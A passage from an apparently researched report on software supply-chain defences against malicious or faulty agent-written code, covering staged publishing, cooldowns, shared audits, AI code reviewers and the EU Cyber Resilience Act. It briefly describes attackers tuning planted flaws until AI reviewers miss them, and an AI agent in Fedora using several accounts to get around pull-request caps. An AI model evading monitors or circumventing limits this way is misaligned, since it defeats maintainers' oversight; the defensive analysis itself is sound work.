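This adds a few minutes per release, plus a delay whenever no maintainer is available. npm is also introducing batches, which let a maintainer approve up to 100 packages with one login challenge. npm tells maintainers to review the names, versions, publishers and hashes, and to inspect the contents "as needed". All 42 of the compromised TanStack packages would fit in one batch. If attackers queued them just before a planned release, a maintainer expecting 42 packages might well approve them.

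The approval, which GitHub calls "proof of presence", shows that someone with the second factor accepted the release, but not that they opened any of its files. Jia Tan could have approved the backdoored xz releases in seconds. npm warns that staging "does not make your account or org more secure", so maintainers still have to protect their logins. GitHub says that since June 2026, npm has made high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to react.

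npm doesn't show which projects use staging, so it's hard to tell how many do. Commit searched public workflow files for the staging command and in June 2026 named three adopters: nanoid (208 million downloads a week), preact (23 million) and nanospy. It gave no total, and such a search misses maintainers who stage releases from their own computers. Some readers quoted in InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* doubted that maintainers would bother, and one asked whether npm should enforce staging by default.

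npm is moving part of the way. It plans to stop tokens that bypass the second factor from publishing directly in January 2027, according to GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026). It now also offers tokens that can only stage new versions. A thief with one of these could still move the "latest" label to an older version with a known flaw, and a plain install would then fetch that version. Projects that use trusted publishing can still choose to publish directly, so approval by a person will remain optional. NuGet, Microsoft's registry for .NET components, introduced its own version of staging in November 2026, as Douglas (2026) announced in *Introducing staged publishing on NuGet.org*.

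### Waiting a few days

Users can protect themselves without waiting for maintainers to adopt staging. They can set their tools to ignore any release less than, say, seven days old, in the hope that somebody will expose a malicious one in the meantime. The developer William Woodruff argued for this delay, called a dependency cooldown, in November 2025 after looking at ten prominent attacks. In eight of them, less than a week passed between the start of the attack and its discovery, according to Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026). Woodruff therefore recommended seven days and estimated that this would reduce exposure by 80 to 90%. Ten well-known attacks are a small sample, and it excludes any attack that nobody has found yet.

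Recent attacks support a short wait. On 31 March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library for web requests. Within five minutes, Dependabot had put one into a public repository, and at least 895 public repositories upgraded to a malicious version, according to GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning*. The monitoring company Datadog says the attack was discovered roughly three hours after release and calculates that even a 12-hour cooldown would have blocked it. Datadog calls 12 hours an aggressive minimum and says the usual advice is a week.

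The xz backdoor was also among Woodruff's ten attacks, and a seven-day wait would have ended almost four weeks before Freund's discovery.

*Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026), a roundup of sixteen weeks of news up to early September 2026, found that cooldowns had appeared in more package tools than any other new feature. Many users still have to turn them on. npm's own setting is off by default, according to JFrog's support page *ARTIFACTORY*. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular repositories using Dependabot (9.2%) had adopted a cooldown by the end of April 2026. Of the adopters that set a general delay, 64.3% chose seven days. More than half of the projects that adopted a cooldown purely for security did so in response to a warning from a code-checking program.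 None had dropped the feature completely by the end of the study. Since July, Dependabot has applied a three-day cooldown by default to projects that had not chosen one.

#### Urgent fixes

Dependabot's default cooldown doesn't delay security updates, and several other tools have a similar exception. The exception applies only after an advisory, a public notice that a version has a flaw, is published. Until then, a cooldown delays the fix like any other release, while attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. AI tools have made finding the flaw this way much faster.

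The risk of waiting to install an update depends on the user. A reader commenting on the LWN article *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) pointed out that attackers can't always try a new flaw on every site at once. If they can probe only 1% of sites a day, a typical site that waits a week has about a 7% chance of being probed in that time. Attackers would probably probe a bank or a popular web service early, so it shouldn't count on those odds.

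#### Does somebody else have to be attacked first?

Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that cooldowns work because other people don't use them. People who install a release at once become unpaid testers, and users who wait learn from what happens to them. Woodruff replied that warnings about malware come mostly from security companies, which have a financial incentive to find it quickly and don't need victims to do so.

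A user reported the LiteLLM attack after 79 minutes, by which time people and servers had downloaded the malicious versions roughly 62,000 times, assuming a steady rate. Suppose a report always takes about 62,000 installs. If nine in ten users had been waiting out a seven-day cooldown, installs would have come in at a tenth of the rate, and the report would have arrived after about 13 hours. If 99 in 100 had been waiting, it would have taken five and a half days. With 999 in 1,000, it would have taken 55 days, long after the cooldown ended. In this simple model, cooldowns change who the victims are but don't reduce their number before the first report, and if too many people wait, the cooldown ends before anyone reports the attack and so protects no one.

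If scanners find the malware first, the number of installs doesn't matter and Woodruff is right. Scanners are good at spotting conspicuous malware. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) used a new scanner to find malicious packages on PyPI, 94.4% of which attacked during installation. Code that waits two weeks before doing anything harmful is harder for them to spot, and Datadog expects patient attackers to turn to it as cooldowns spread. The security companies' help isn't guaranteed either, since they scan open-source packages partly to advertise their products.

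### Paterson's alternative: an upload queue

Paterson proposes that the registry hold each release for a few days before making it available to everyone. At present, when a maintainer uploads a release to PyPI, the registry receives it (publication) and makes it available (distribution) at the same time. During the delay, scanners could examine the package, the registry could show the public a diff against the previous version, and volunteers could test it. The registry would also notify all the project's maintainers, who might not otherwise know about a release that an attacker had uploaded with a stolen token.

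A registry queue has clear advantages over cooldowns. The registry sets it up once, so each project doesn't have to find the right cooldown setting, which had at least ten different names across the tools Nesbitt examined in March. The queue also protects people who forget to set a cooldown or who install something outside the project where they set one. A developer with a cooldown on one project could still have got the malware by installing LiteLLM outside that project with a single command. With a queue, only people who choose to test new releases do so.

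Paterson models the upload queue on Debian, where packages wait in unstable before moving to testing. But people do install packages from unstable, and one of them found the xz backdoor. An upload queue would need enough volunteers to try out waiting releases in the same way. One LWN reader commented that programmers who had tired of distributions were now proposing to recreate them, including the gatekeeping.

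Much of the burden would fall on maintainers. A maintainer who adds a function to a library to use it in another project that afternoon would have to wait, and a chain of four such packages could take four times as long. A registry could avoid this by giving a queued version to anyone who explicitly asks for it, as another reader suggested. Notifications may also go unseen, because many packages have only one maintainer, who may be away for the weekend.

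Paterson suggests funding the work by charging companies for faster manual review. The automated checks would still run in full. The fees could raise useful revenue, but they would also give the registry a reason to keep the ordinary wait long.

Woodruff agreed that a queue would be better than cooldowns but thought instant distribution would be hard to take away now that developers are used to it. PyPI had announced no plans for a queue when Brockmeier wrote in April 2026. npm's malware scan has since created one that typically lasts about five minutes. That is long enough for an automated scan, since the scanner in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* took an average of 34 seconds per package, but a maintainer who is asleep would not see an email in time. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomed the change but questioned how running GitHub's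 existing scanner earlier would help, arguing that it had been leaving hundreds of malicious packages online every day.

### Sharing the work of reading

Under the designs so far, a release can reach users without anyone having read it. This matters more when upstream hasn't reviewed every change, and *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (Imtiaz and Williams, 2022) found that it often hadn't. The study's tool, Depdive, traces the changes in an update back to the project's repository and measures how much of that code was reviewed. Across packages from npm, PyPI and the registries for Rust and Ruby, 52.5% of updates had been only partly reviewed, and only 9.0% of packages had full review for every update studied. These figures date from before coding agents were common.

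Companies can read updates themselves, but many would then be reading the same code. Mozilla developed cargo-vet, a tool for the Rust language that lets them divide the work. Each organisation publishes a file listing the versions it has audited and the standard it used, and others can import that file. *Cargo Sherlock* (2025), which describes a tool for scoring the trustworthiness of Rust packages, draws on such records from Google, Mozilla, the Bytecode Alliance and others. *Trusting code in the wild* (2024) also lists cargo-crev, an older system in which individual reviewers sign their reviews and users decide which reviewers to trust.

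#### One update

Suppose there is a Rust version of the leap-year library and that other programs use it to reject expired login certificates. An agent's fix in version 2.4.1 includes this change, where a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign an added one:

```
 pub fn is_expired(expiry: Date, today: Date) -> bool {
-    today > expiry
+    today.year() >= expiry.year()
+        && today.day_of_year() > expiry.day_of_year()
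 }
```

Firm B uses the library and has already read version 2.4.0 in full. Firm A has read only the difference between the two versions. B imports A's file, so cargo-vet now has these two records:

```
# Firm B's own audit
[[audits.leapdates]]
who = "Firm B"
criteria = "safe-to-deploy"
version = "2.4.0"

# Imported from Firm A
[[audits.leapdates]]
who = "Firm A"
criteria = "safe-to-deploy"
delta = "2.4.0 -> 2.4.1"
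```

Together the records cover all of version 2.4.1, so B's automated check passes and nobody at B reads the new lines. If A had certified the change only as "safe-to-run", which is meant for code that developers run on their own machines or in tests, the check would have failed for a product that B ships. B would then have had to read the change itself or find another auditor.

But the new lines are wrong. They reject a certificate only if today's date falls later in the calendar year than the expiry date, even if the certificate expired in an earlier year. If a certificate expired on 20 December 2026, the code correctly rejects it for the rest of that month but accepts it again from 1 January 2027.

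Firm A could have certified this in good faith. "Safe-to-deploy" means that the code won't introduce a serious security vulnerability into production software that handles untrusted input. The standard requires auditors to understand any code that switches off Rust's memory protections or uses powerful functions, such as those that reach files or the network, but not to check all of the program's logic. The new lines contain no such code, so an auditor who looked only for dangerous operations would probably miss the mistake, though working through a few dates would reveal it. The record looks the same whichever way the auditor worked, and everyone who imports it relies on the audit even if the auditor missed the mistake.

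#### How much the audits cover

Published figures for how much of the Rust registry these shared records cover are hard to find, but cargo-vet reports coverage for each project that uses it. A successful check might end with "31 fully audited, 2 partially audited, 117 exempted" (the numbers are invented). A company can't read 150 dependencies on the day it adopts cargo-vet, so the tool starts by exempting them all. A company can also choose to trust everything a particular person publishes. A check can therefore pass when people have read only about a fifth of the dependencies, and a customer who wants to know how much was reviewed should ask for that line.

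Companies that import an audit are also free-riding, but they rely on someone else having read the code rather than on someone else getting infected. The more serious problem is getting the code read at all, since few companies have a reason to audit a component that only their competitors use. Audit records will therefore tend to cover what large contributors need for their own products.

### Curated collections

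An organisation can also do the checking centrally and offer only the releases that pass. Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, proposes such collections partly for AI agents, which would have to build programs from certified components. Each component would go through four stages:

1. Automated tools check its provenance, its dependencies and whether its build is reproducible.
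2. Human auditors inspect the sensitive parts of the code and consider how someone could abuse it.
3. The component runs in an isolated environment, where testers check that it behaves as expected.
4. The repository assigns a level of assurance and publishes the component with a machine-readable description of what it does.

Enyedi's example of an existing curated collection is Azure Verified Modules, a set of Microsoft templates for setting up cloud services. Microsoft's engineers maintain the templates to a common standard. The example shows that a company can run a curated collection, but Microsoft controls both the rules and the code, which makes this much easier than curating thousands of libraries written by strangers.

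Enyedi is also too confident that running components in isolation would have kept the xz backdoor from being certified. The malicious script ran only in builds of Debian packages or RPMs, so testers who simply compiled the library would have got a clean copy. The proposal's requirement for a reproducible build wouldn't have helped either, since the compromised package met it. Human auditors would have had a better chance if they read the build scripts in the release archive as well as the library's code.

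Certification would have to start again with every version, or at least cover every change. If it took two weeks and the library published a release every week, the certified version would always be at least one release behind. The auditors would also need a fast route for security fixes, with the same risk of abuse as in an upload queue.

#### Commercial catalogues

Companies already sell access to components they have vetted, but "vetted" can mean different things. Some vendors rebuild components from source, as Chainguard does for the Python, Java and JavaScript libraries it markets, using public source code. This helps protect against malware that exists only in the published file. The malicious LiteLLM releases never went through the project's repository, so a vendor building from the repository would not have included the malware.

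Whether rebuilding from source would have stopped the Red Hat attack depends on which commits a vendor built. The attackers had put their code into the repository, in commits outside any branch, and the provenance records named the pipeline that built it. A vendor that rebuilt whatever commit a record pointed to could have reproduced the malware. Building only from the main branch would have avoided it, but the vendor would still have passed on any harmful change that a maintainer had merged there.

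Other vendors inspect releases without rebuilding them. Sonatype, which sells such a service, argues in *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* that waiting before installing a release doesn't identify malicious behaviour. It says its own product examines each release when a customer requests it and decides "based on signals" whether to allow it. The criticism of cooldowns is fair, but the claim for the product is harder to judge because customers can't tell from it how often the signals miss an attack or block a harmless release.

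Rebuilding code or inspecting it automatically doesn't mean that a person has read it. A buyer who wants human review should ask the vendor whether its staff read every changed line, only the lines a program flagged, or none, and whether they repeat any review for each new version.

### A harmful change that looks correct

Most of these checks would let through a change like the certificate error in version 2.4.1. The code is short and tidy, and it works whenever both dates fall in the same year, so an agent's tests could easily pass. The error could be accidental or deliberate.

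Staged publishing wouldn't catch this change, because the person approving the release has usually already accepted it or trusts whoever did. A cooldown wouldn't help much either. The new lines don't steal passwords, contact a server or run during installation, so a scanner has nothing to look for, and users are unlikely to report a login that succeeds. *Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities across the registry, found that half of npm's known vulnerabilities took about 71 months or longer to reach a public database after the first affected release, some 300 times as long as a seven-day cooldown. An upload queue would at least make the diff public, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone studied the code.

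Of the designs here, only shared audits and human-certified repositories have a reasonable chance of catching the error, and only if the auditor checks what the code does as well as what it has access to. Enyedi's proposal could make this much easier, because each certified component would come with a description of its behaviour, including invariants, which are statements that must always be true. For this function, one invariant would be that a certificate counts as expired on every day after its expiry date. A program could test that with thousands of random pairs of dates and would find a counterexample almost immediately. But if the agent that wrote the change also writes the invariant, it may repeat the mistake there.

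## Can these checks keep up with agent-written code?

An auditor needs several minutes to find the mistake in the certificate function, while a computer can try thousands of pairs of dates in under a second. Other checks also rely either mainly on computing, which a registry can buy more of when uploads increase, or on the time of people who understand code, which is much harder to increase.

| Check | Work for each release | When a person has to step in |
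|---|---|---|
| Signature or provenance record | A fraction of a second of computing | The signer or build service changes unexpectedly |
| Malware scan | Seconds or minutes of computing | The scanner raises an alarm |
| Rebuild | Minutes or hours of computing | The result differs from the published file |
| Approval by a maintainer | A few minutes of a person's time | Always |
| Reading the changes | Often hours of a person's time | Always |

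One recent scanner takes an average of 34 seconds per file. At the 2025 rate of 10,700 uploaded files a day, PyPI could scan every file with four or five machines running around the clock. If uploads rose tenfold, it would need about 42 machines, which it could rent within a day. Having people spend an hour checking each file would take 1,300 reviewers at the 2025 rate and 13,000 after a tenfold rise.

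People also have to follow up whenever the automated checks find something. Rebuilding is therefore manageable for Debian, where few packages fail to match, but not yet for PyPI, where most do.

### When the backlog stops shrinking

Whether reviewers can keep up depends on three quantities:

load = (changes per week × hours per change) / reviewer hours per week

The table works this out for an invented project whose maintainers have 15 hours a week for review and need half an hour per change, so they can review 30 changes a week.

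| Changes per week | Hours needed | Load | Changes waiting or under review after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.67 | About 2 |
| 28 | 14 | 0.93 | About 14 |
| 40 | 20 | 1.33 | About 520 |
| 80 | 40 | 2.67 | About 2,600 |

When the load is below one, the backlog settles at a level that depends on how irregularly changes arrive. The first two rows use a standard formula for random arrivals and review times, load / (1 − load). The backlog rises sharply as the load approaches one, and going from 20 changes a week to 28 makes it seven times as long. When the load is above one, the backlog keeps growing. At 40 changes a week, it grows by ten changes each week, and a contributor who joined the queue after a year would wait about 17 weeks.

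Most maintainers don't let a queue grow like this. They close some proposed changes unread and spend less time on the rest. To get through 80 changes in 15 hours, they would have to read each one in about 11 minutes. The backlog would disappear, and the project's records would show prompt reviews. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers, reports this pattern, in which more AI-written changes lead to fatigue and to shallow or missed reviews.

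Agents can also increase the time it takes to review each change. In the same study, 31% of developers said that, about half the time or more, they found problems the author should have caught, and 24% said authors couldn't explain or justify a change that often. A reviewer who can't get an explanation from the author has to work out the reasons for the change alone.

### Why most alarms are false

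Programs can reduce how much code people have to read by flagging suspicious releases for them to review. How well this works depends on how rare bad releases are. Suppose one release in 10,000 is bad, and a scanner detects 99% of bad releases but raises a false alarm for 1% of good ones.

| Out of 1,000,000 releases | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad ones | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 good ones | 9,999 | 989,901 |

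The scanner raises 10,098 alarms, of which 99 (about 1%) are real. At PyPI's upload rate, counting each file as a release, it would raise about 108 alarms a day. If each took 20 minutes to investigate, finding one bad release would take 36 staff hours a day.

Detecting more bad releases would hardly help, because the scanner already finds nearly all of them. For half of the alarms to be real, its developers would have to cut false alarms from one in 100 good releases to about one in 10,000. Running a second scanner with the same error rates on only the flagged releases would achieve the same result if the two scanners' mistakes were independent. Scanners that look for the same signs tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

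### Predicting which changes need attention

Maintainers who can't read all the code they receive can try to prioritize what they read. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 33,707 agent pull requests to predict which ones would take the most effort to review, defined as the top 20% by number of reviews and comments. The model uses only what is known when the agent opens the pull request, such as the number of lines changed, the types of file and the length of the description.

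The researchers measured the model's accuracy by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen high-effort pull request above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.96 on later pull requests, which could come from repositories in its training data, and about 0.83 on repositories outside that data. Ranking pull requests by size alone scored 0.93 on the first test but only 0.65 on the second.

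If maintainers read only the 20% of pull requests with the highest predicted effort, they would catch 69% of the high-effort ones, compared with 20% if they chose at random. In the invented project with 40 changes a week, they would read eight and leave the other 32 unread. Even at an hour and a half each, reading the eight would take 12 hours and bring the load down to 0.8.

Some of those 32 could be dangerous, because the model predicts effort, not danger. The faulty certificate check replaces one line with two, so the model would probably rank it near the bottom. More training data of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because a dangerous change that reviewers approved without comment is recorded as easy. An attacker can also keep a patch small and give it a reassuring description. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that catching subtle logic errors will need a different kind of model.

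A distributor could instead rank changes by possible harm and review build scripts, login code, and new dependencies first. Treude and Baltes found some form of review prioritised by risk in 14 of the 50 documents they examined, but found no measurements of whether prioritising this way improves review.

### AI reviewers

When an AI reviews code, the reading takes computing power instead of a person's time. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified about 2.83 million agent-written pull requests on GitHub, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review. The practice was rare in early 2025, when they counted fewer than 100 cases in three months. The same product, most often GitHub's Copilot, wrote and reviewed the change in 208,145 of the reviewed pull requests. Where the data included times, the first AI review typically arrived within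 five minutes. The study counts reviews and comments but doesn't measure whether the reviewers were right.

#### What they find

AI reviewers are getting better at finding known bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 pull requests from 98 GitHub repositories, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. A leading model from February 2026 identified the bug in its top five comments 47.7% of the time. By July, the best model reached 71.9%, at about $3 per review. That model did noticeably worse on two large private codebases, where fewer of the bugs were visible in the diff.

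Human reviewers had caught about half of these bugs before the merge. People and the best AI reviewer together would have caught 82.1%, because they tended to find different problems. People were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and the models were better at finding severe bugs.

Results were similar for vulnerabilities. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes that had introduced security flaws into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. On average, they found 73.1% of memory errors but only 51.5% of logic errors, the same kind of error as the certificate mistake.

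These two studies measure how many known flaws a reviewer finds, but not how often it objects to good code. A reviewer that decides which changes to admit must also accept correct ones, and models do less well when researchers test both. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude models on 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed the ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong. Every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, even at its highest effort setting. The strongest model, Opus 5.5, rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones.

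The true rate of wrong acceptances may be lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026) got worse results in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They asked ten models to judge 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong, and the models were right 53% of the time. The lenient models accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41 to 58% of the correct code.

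AI reviewers are much more useful against ordinary mistakes than against rare sabotage, because their usefulness again depends on how common bad code is. Suppose Opus 5.5 at medium effort reviews a stream of patches in which one in six is wrong, roughly the share that Shen and colleagues report for Django patches that pass the ordinary tests. About 65% of its rejections would be justified, and 91% of the patches it accepted would be correct, up from 83% before review. If only one patch in 10,000 were bad, a reviewer with the same error rates would raise more than a thousand false alarms for each bad patch it caught.

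An attacker planting a flaw can also test a draft against the same public models and revise it until none of them flags it. Yang, He and colleagues saw reviewers accept misleading descriptions and code comments, which an attacker can also write. A distributor has a small advantage because it can give the reviewer the code without the upstream description.

The cost is manageable. Reviewing PyPI's 10,700 daily files at $3 each would cost about $32,000 a day. Opus 5.5 at medium effort cost about nine cents per Django patch, and at that rate the total would be about $1,000 a day. Whole releases are larger than single pull requests, so the real figures would be higher, but still far below the cost of paying people to read everything.

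#### Do authors and reviewers share blind spots?

Two reviewers who each miss 30% of flaws will together miss 9% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 30% if they always miss the same flaws. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an author and a reviewer from the same model family are closer to the second case because they learned from the same data and were rewarded in the same way. If an agent overlooks next year's dates when it writes a change, a related model that reviews the change may overlook them for the same reason.

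There is good evidence that models miss many of the same flaws. In the vulnerability study by Yang, Yang and colleagues, all eight models missed the same 23 flaws. If the models' misses were independent, the expected number missed by all eight would be about 0.05. The researchers point out that shared training data is only one possible reason. Some flaws may be hard for anyone to find, and the model that graded the answers may have been too strict. Using more than three models helped little, since three together found 238 flaws and all eight found 242.

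Using a different model to review the work seems to help somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a different company's model raised the share to 56.7%. However, two reviews by the other company's model did almost as well as the mixed pair, so that model may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was different. The study is small and used models from early 2026.

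Self-review can also help. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex could improve its drafts by reviewing them, while Claude had little to gain, probably because it had already checked more of its work while writing.

More thorough checks can find some of the flaws that every model missed, but they also give people more to read. Yang, Yang and colleagues also ran Claude in a program designed for security reviews, and it found six of the flaws that all eight models had missed. Each of those six reports contained at least 14 findings, and someone would have had to go through them to find the right one.

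Distributors would probably benefit from reviewing a change with a different company's model from the one that wrote it, but they often won't know which model that was. A test or specification from someone other than the change's author is a more dependable check, because it gives the reviewer something to compare the code with.

### Limiting what comes in

Several projects have also reduced their load by accepting fewer proposals. According to Willison (2026), Mitchell Hashimoto released a system called Vouch in February 2026 in response to worthless AI-generated pull requests. Hashimoto's terminal program, Ghostty, uses it to automatically close pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for. Ghostty asks newcomers to apply by filling in a template briefly, in their own words and without AI. Existing contributors had to apply too. Projects can also "denounce" someone to block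 them, and each project sets its own criteria.

GitHub has added similar controls to its own service:

- Since February 2026, maintainers have been able to turn pull requests off or accept them only from people with write access, as explained in GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026).
- Since June, they have been able to cap the number of pull requests that each person without write access has open at once. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) says that trusted contributors can be exempt and that drafts don't count.
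- Since August, an organisation has been able to set one cap for all its repositories, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

An agent's pull requests count towards its user's cap, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. In the capacity model, a cap keeps the backlog from growing forever, because contributors who reach it can't add more until the maintainers have dealt with what is there. Choinière (2026, *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*) set the cap at 20 for GRASS, a mapping program, to protect the project from a flood by one user without bothering regular contributors. The backlog could still be large, since fifty outsiders at that cap would have 1,000 pull requests open between them. Someone with several accounts can also get around a cap, and the agent active in Fedora used at least two.

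Some projects no longer accept any outside code. Treude and Baltes report that the web browser project Ladybird takes code only from its maintainers. OpenAI's Codex repository is also closed to outside code, because its developers can easily have Codex write the code.

These limits restrict careful newcomers as well as careless ones. Treude and Baltes cite earlier research in which project owners judged newcomers by their visible activity before giving them the right to merge. If newcomers can't contribute, fewer of them will become maintainers, and the project may have fewer reviewer hours in five years. Nobody has yet measured this effect.

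Limiting outside contributions also does little for distributors. A vouched contributor can send agent-written code, and maintainers can use agents themselves, so a project that stops accepting outside pull requests may still release more code than before. Vouching wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan, who earned Collin's trust over many months with useful patches.

### Machine-checked proofs

A machine-checked proof shows that a program meets a written specification, and a computer verifies every step. Checking a finished proof takes only computing, but writing one used to take far too long for most software. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, spent about twenty person-years on the proof, which took some 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of C. AI agents can now do much of this writing, and in one recent mathematics project they wrote all the code of a long proof.

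Most of the verified code in widely used components does cryptography. Firefox has included encryption code from the verified library HACL\* since 2017, and the Linux kernel contains some of it. Python's developers replaced the language's built-in hash functions with HACL\* code after researchers found a memory error in the old version. Chrome's and Amazon's encryption libraries use verified arithmetic. Cryptography suits verification because the code is small, rarely needs new features and has an exact mathematical definition. Few date libraries or image viewers have a written specification, so somebody would have to write one before the code could be verified.

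People still have to read the specification. Suppose an agent submits the faulty certificate check along with a proof that "the function never rejects a certificate that is still valid". The claim is true, because the code rejects a certificate only when today's date is later than the expiry date, so a proof checker would accept the proof. But the specification doesn't require the function to reject every expired certificate, and the code fails to do that. A reviewer who asked what the specification didn't cover could notice the gap without reading any code.

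Even experts can leave important things out of a specification. In 2017, researchers broke the procedure that Wi-Fi devices use to agree on an encryption key, although others had published a proof of its security. The proof was correct, but it didn't cover what happened when a device installed the same key twice.

Proofs could still save reviewers a lot of time, because a specification is often shorter than the code and changes less often. An agent could rewrite a verified function fifty times, and the distributor's computers could check the proof for each version. A person would need to review the work only when the specification changed.

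### Reading only the critical components

For everything else, a distributor that wants people to read the code has to choose a few components. The table shows the effect with invented figures. In it, each component has a release every two weeks, each release takes three hours to read, and each reviewer can read for 25 hours a week.

| Components on the list | Releases per week | Hours per week | Reviewers needed |
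|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 750 | 30 |
| 3,500 | 1,750 | 5,250 | 210 |

The larger list is about the size of PyPI's first list of critical projects. A group of large companies or a government could realistically pay for thirty reviewers, though a volunteer project probably couldn't.

The checks may not keep up. Shortening the list of components to check reduces the workload once, but agents may keep increasing it. If the amount of changed code doubled every year, cutting the list from 3,500 components to 500 would offset a little less than three years of growth. The published counts don't report critical components separately, so it is unknown how quickly agents are increasing the changes to them.

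Some critical components also change far more than others. An old compression library may have one release a year, which a reviewer could read thoroughly in a day. A recent version of the Linux kernel had more than 18,000 changes. At ten minutes per change, one person reading 25 hours a week would need more than two years to review them all. A distributor can therefore fully review many small, rarely updated libraries, but it has to rely mainly on upstream's reviewers for the kernel.

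#### Reading releases instead of changes

A distributor normally sees changes one release at a time, which saves some reading. If an agent adds a function and removes it before the next release, the function never appears in the difference between releases. A distribution that skips some upstream versions saves even more reading.

Most of the changed lines are still there, however. If a release contains twenty changes, three hours of reading leaves nine minutes for each, compared with the half hour the hypothetical maintainers spent. Larger diffs also make bugs harder to find. In the study by Yang, He and colleagues, an increase of one standard deviation in diff size (measured on a logarithmic scale) cut an AI reviewer's odds of finding the bug by about 41%. A reviewer that normally finds 72% of bugs would then find about 60%. Mixing several kinds of change, such as program code, tests and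 settings, lowered the odds further.

Reading a whole component is even harder than reading only the changes. *PROBE* (2026) had AI agents audit complete repositories. On five of them, Claude Opus 5 found 21.2% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed, and only 10% of its findings matched one of those bugs. Some of the other findings may have been real bugs that nobody had fixed, but a person would have had to check all of those findings.

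Mistakes can also spread while a distributor waits for a release. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents series of twenty requests, each building on the code from earlier ones. After a mistake that nobody pointed out, agents failed the next request about twice as often. Telling agents once after each failure that their work was wrong, and letting them retry, raised the share of series they completed from 51% to 59%. Upstream can give this feedback after each change, but by the time a distributor reads the release, nineteen more changes may depend on the mistake.

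A distributor can avoid some of these problems by using the release diff to decide where to look. It could pick out the sensitive files that changed, then read the individual changes to those files, along with the discussion, in upstream's repository. This review takes longer per line, but far fewer lines need it.

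## What does the law ask of those who package and integrate open-source code?

Registries and distributions decide for themselves how closely to check a release. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which will apply in full from 11 December 2027, puts the main legal duty on companies that build components into products they sell. The United States relies mostly on contracts and on the government's purchasing conditions, which it has recently relaxed.

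### Whom the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that can connect to a device or network. A manufacturer is anyone who develops such a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even for free. Most integrators that sell products are therefore manufacturers. A "distributor" under the Act is a business, such as a shop, that passes on a finished product unchanged, which is much narrower than the usual meaning in open source.

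These duties cover only products supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". Charging for the product is the obvious example. A supplier can also count as commercial if it sells technical support for more than it costs to provide, uses a free program to sell other services, or requires users' personal data for purposes unrelated to running the software securely. Accepting donations doesn't count if the supplier doesn't intend to make a profit.

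A maintainer who publishes a library without making money from it has no duties under the Act, even if companies build the library into their products, help fund its development or send patches. People who contribute code to a project they aren't responsible for are also exempt, whether they write the code themselves or have an agent write it.

The Act has lighter rules for an open-source software steward, an organisation that gives sustained support to particular open-source projects intended for commercial use and keeps them viable. Some foundations are stewards. A steward must have a documented security policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. Authorities can't fine it for breaking the Act. A steward can't give the software a CE marking, the label a manufacturer uses to declare that a product meets EU requirements.

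*Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a June 2026 warning from OpenSSF that 66% of open-source practitioners were unready for the Act's deadline and unaware of it. Many of them may have nothing to prepare, but a maintainer who sells support needs to find out whether they do.

### What a manufacturer has to check

Manufacturers must exercise due diligence with third-party components "so that those components do not compromise the cybersecurity of the product". This includes open-source components that are themselves exempt. The Act's introductory text says that the right amount of diligence depends on the risk, and that manufacturers should consider one or more of these steps:

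- checking whether the component's maker has shown that it complies with the Act, for example through a CE marking;
- checking that the component gets regular security updates;
- looking for known vulnerabilities in public databases;
- carrying out further security tests.

Checking for a CE marking won't help with most open-source libraries, because they are exempt and don't carry one. Update histories and vulnerability databases are quick to check, but they can't reveal a flaw that nobody has reported. Further tests could find such a flaw, though the list doesn't include reading the code.

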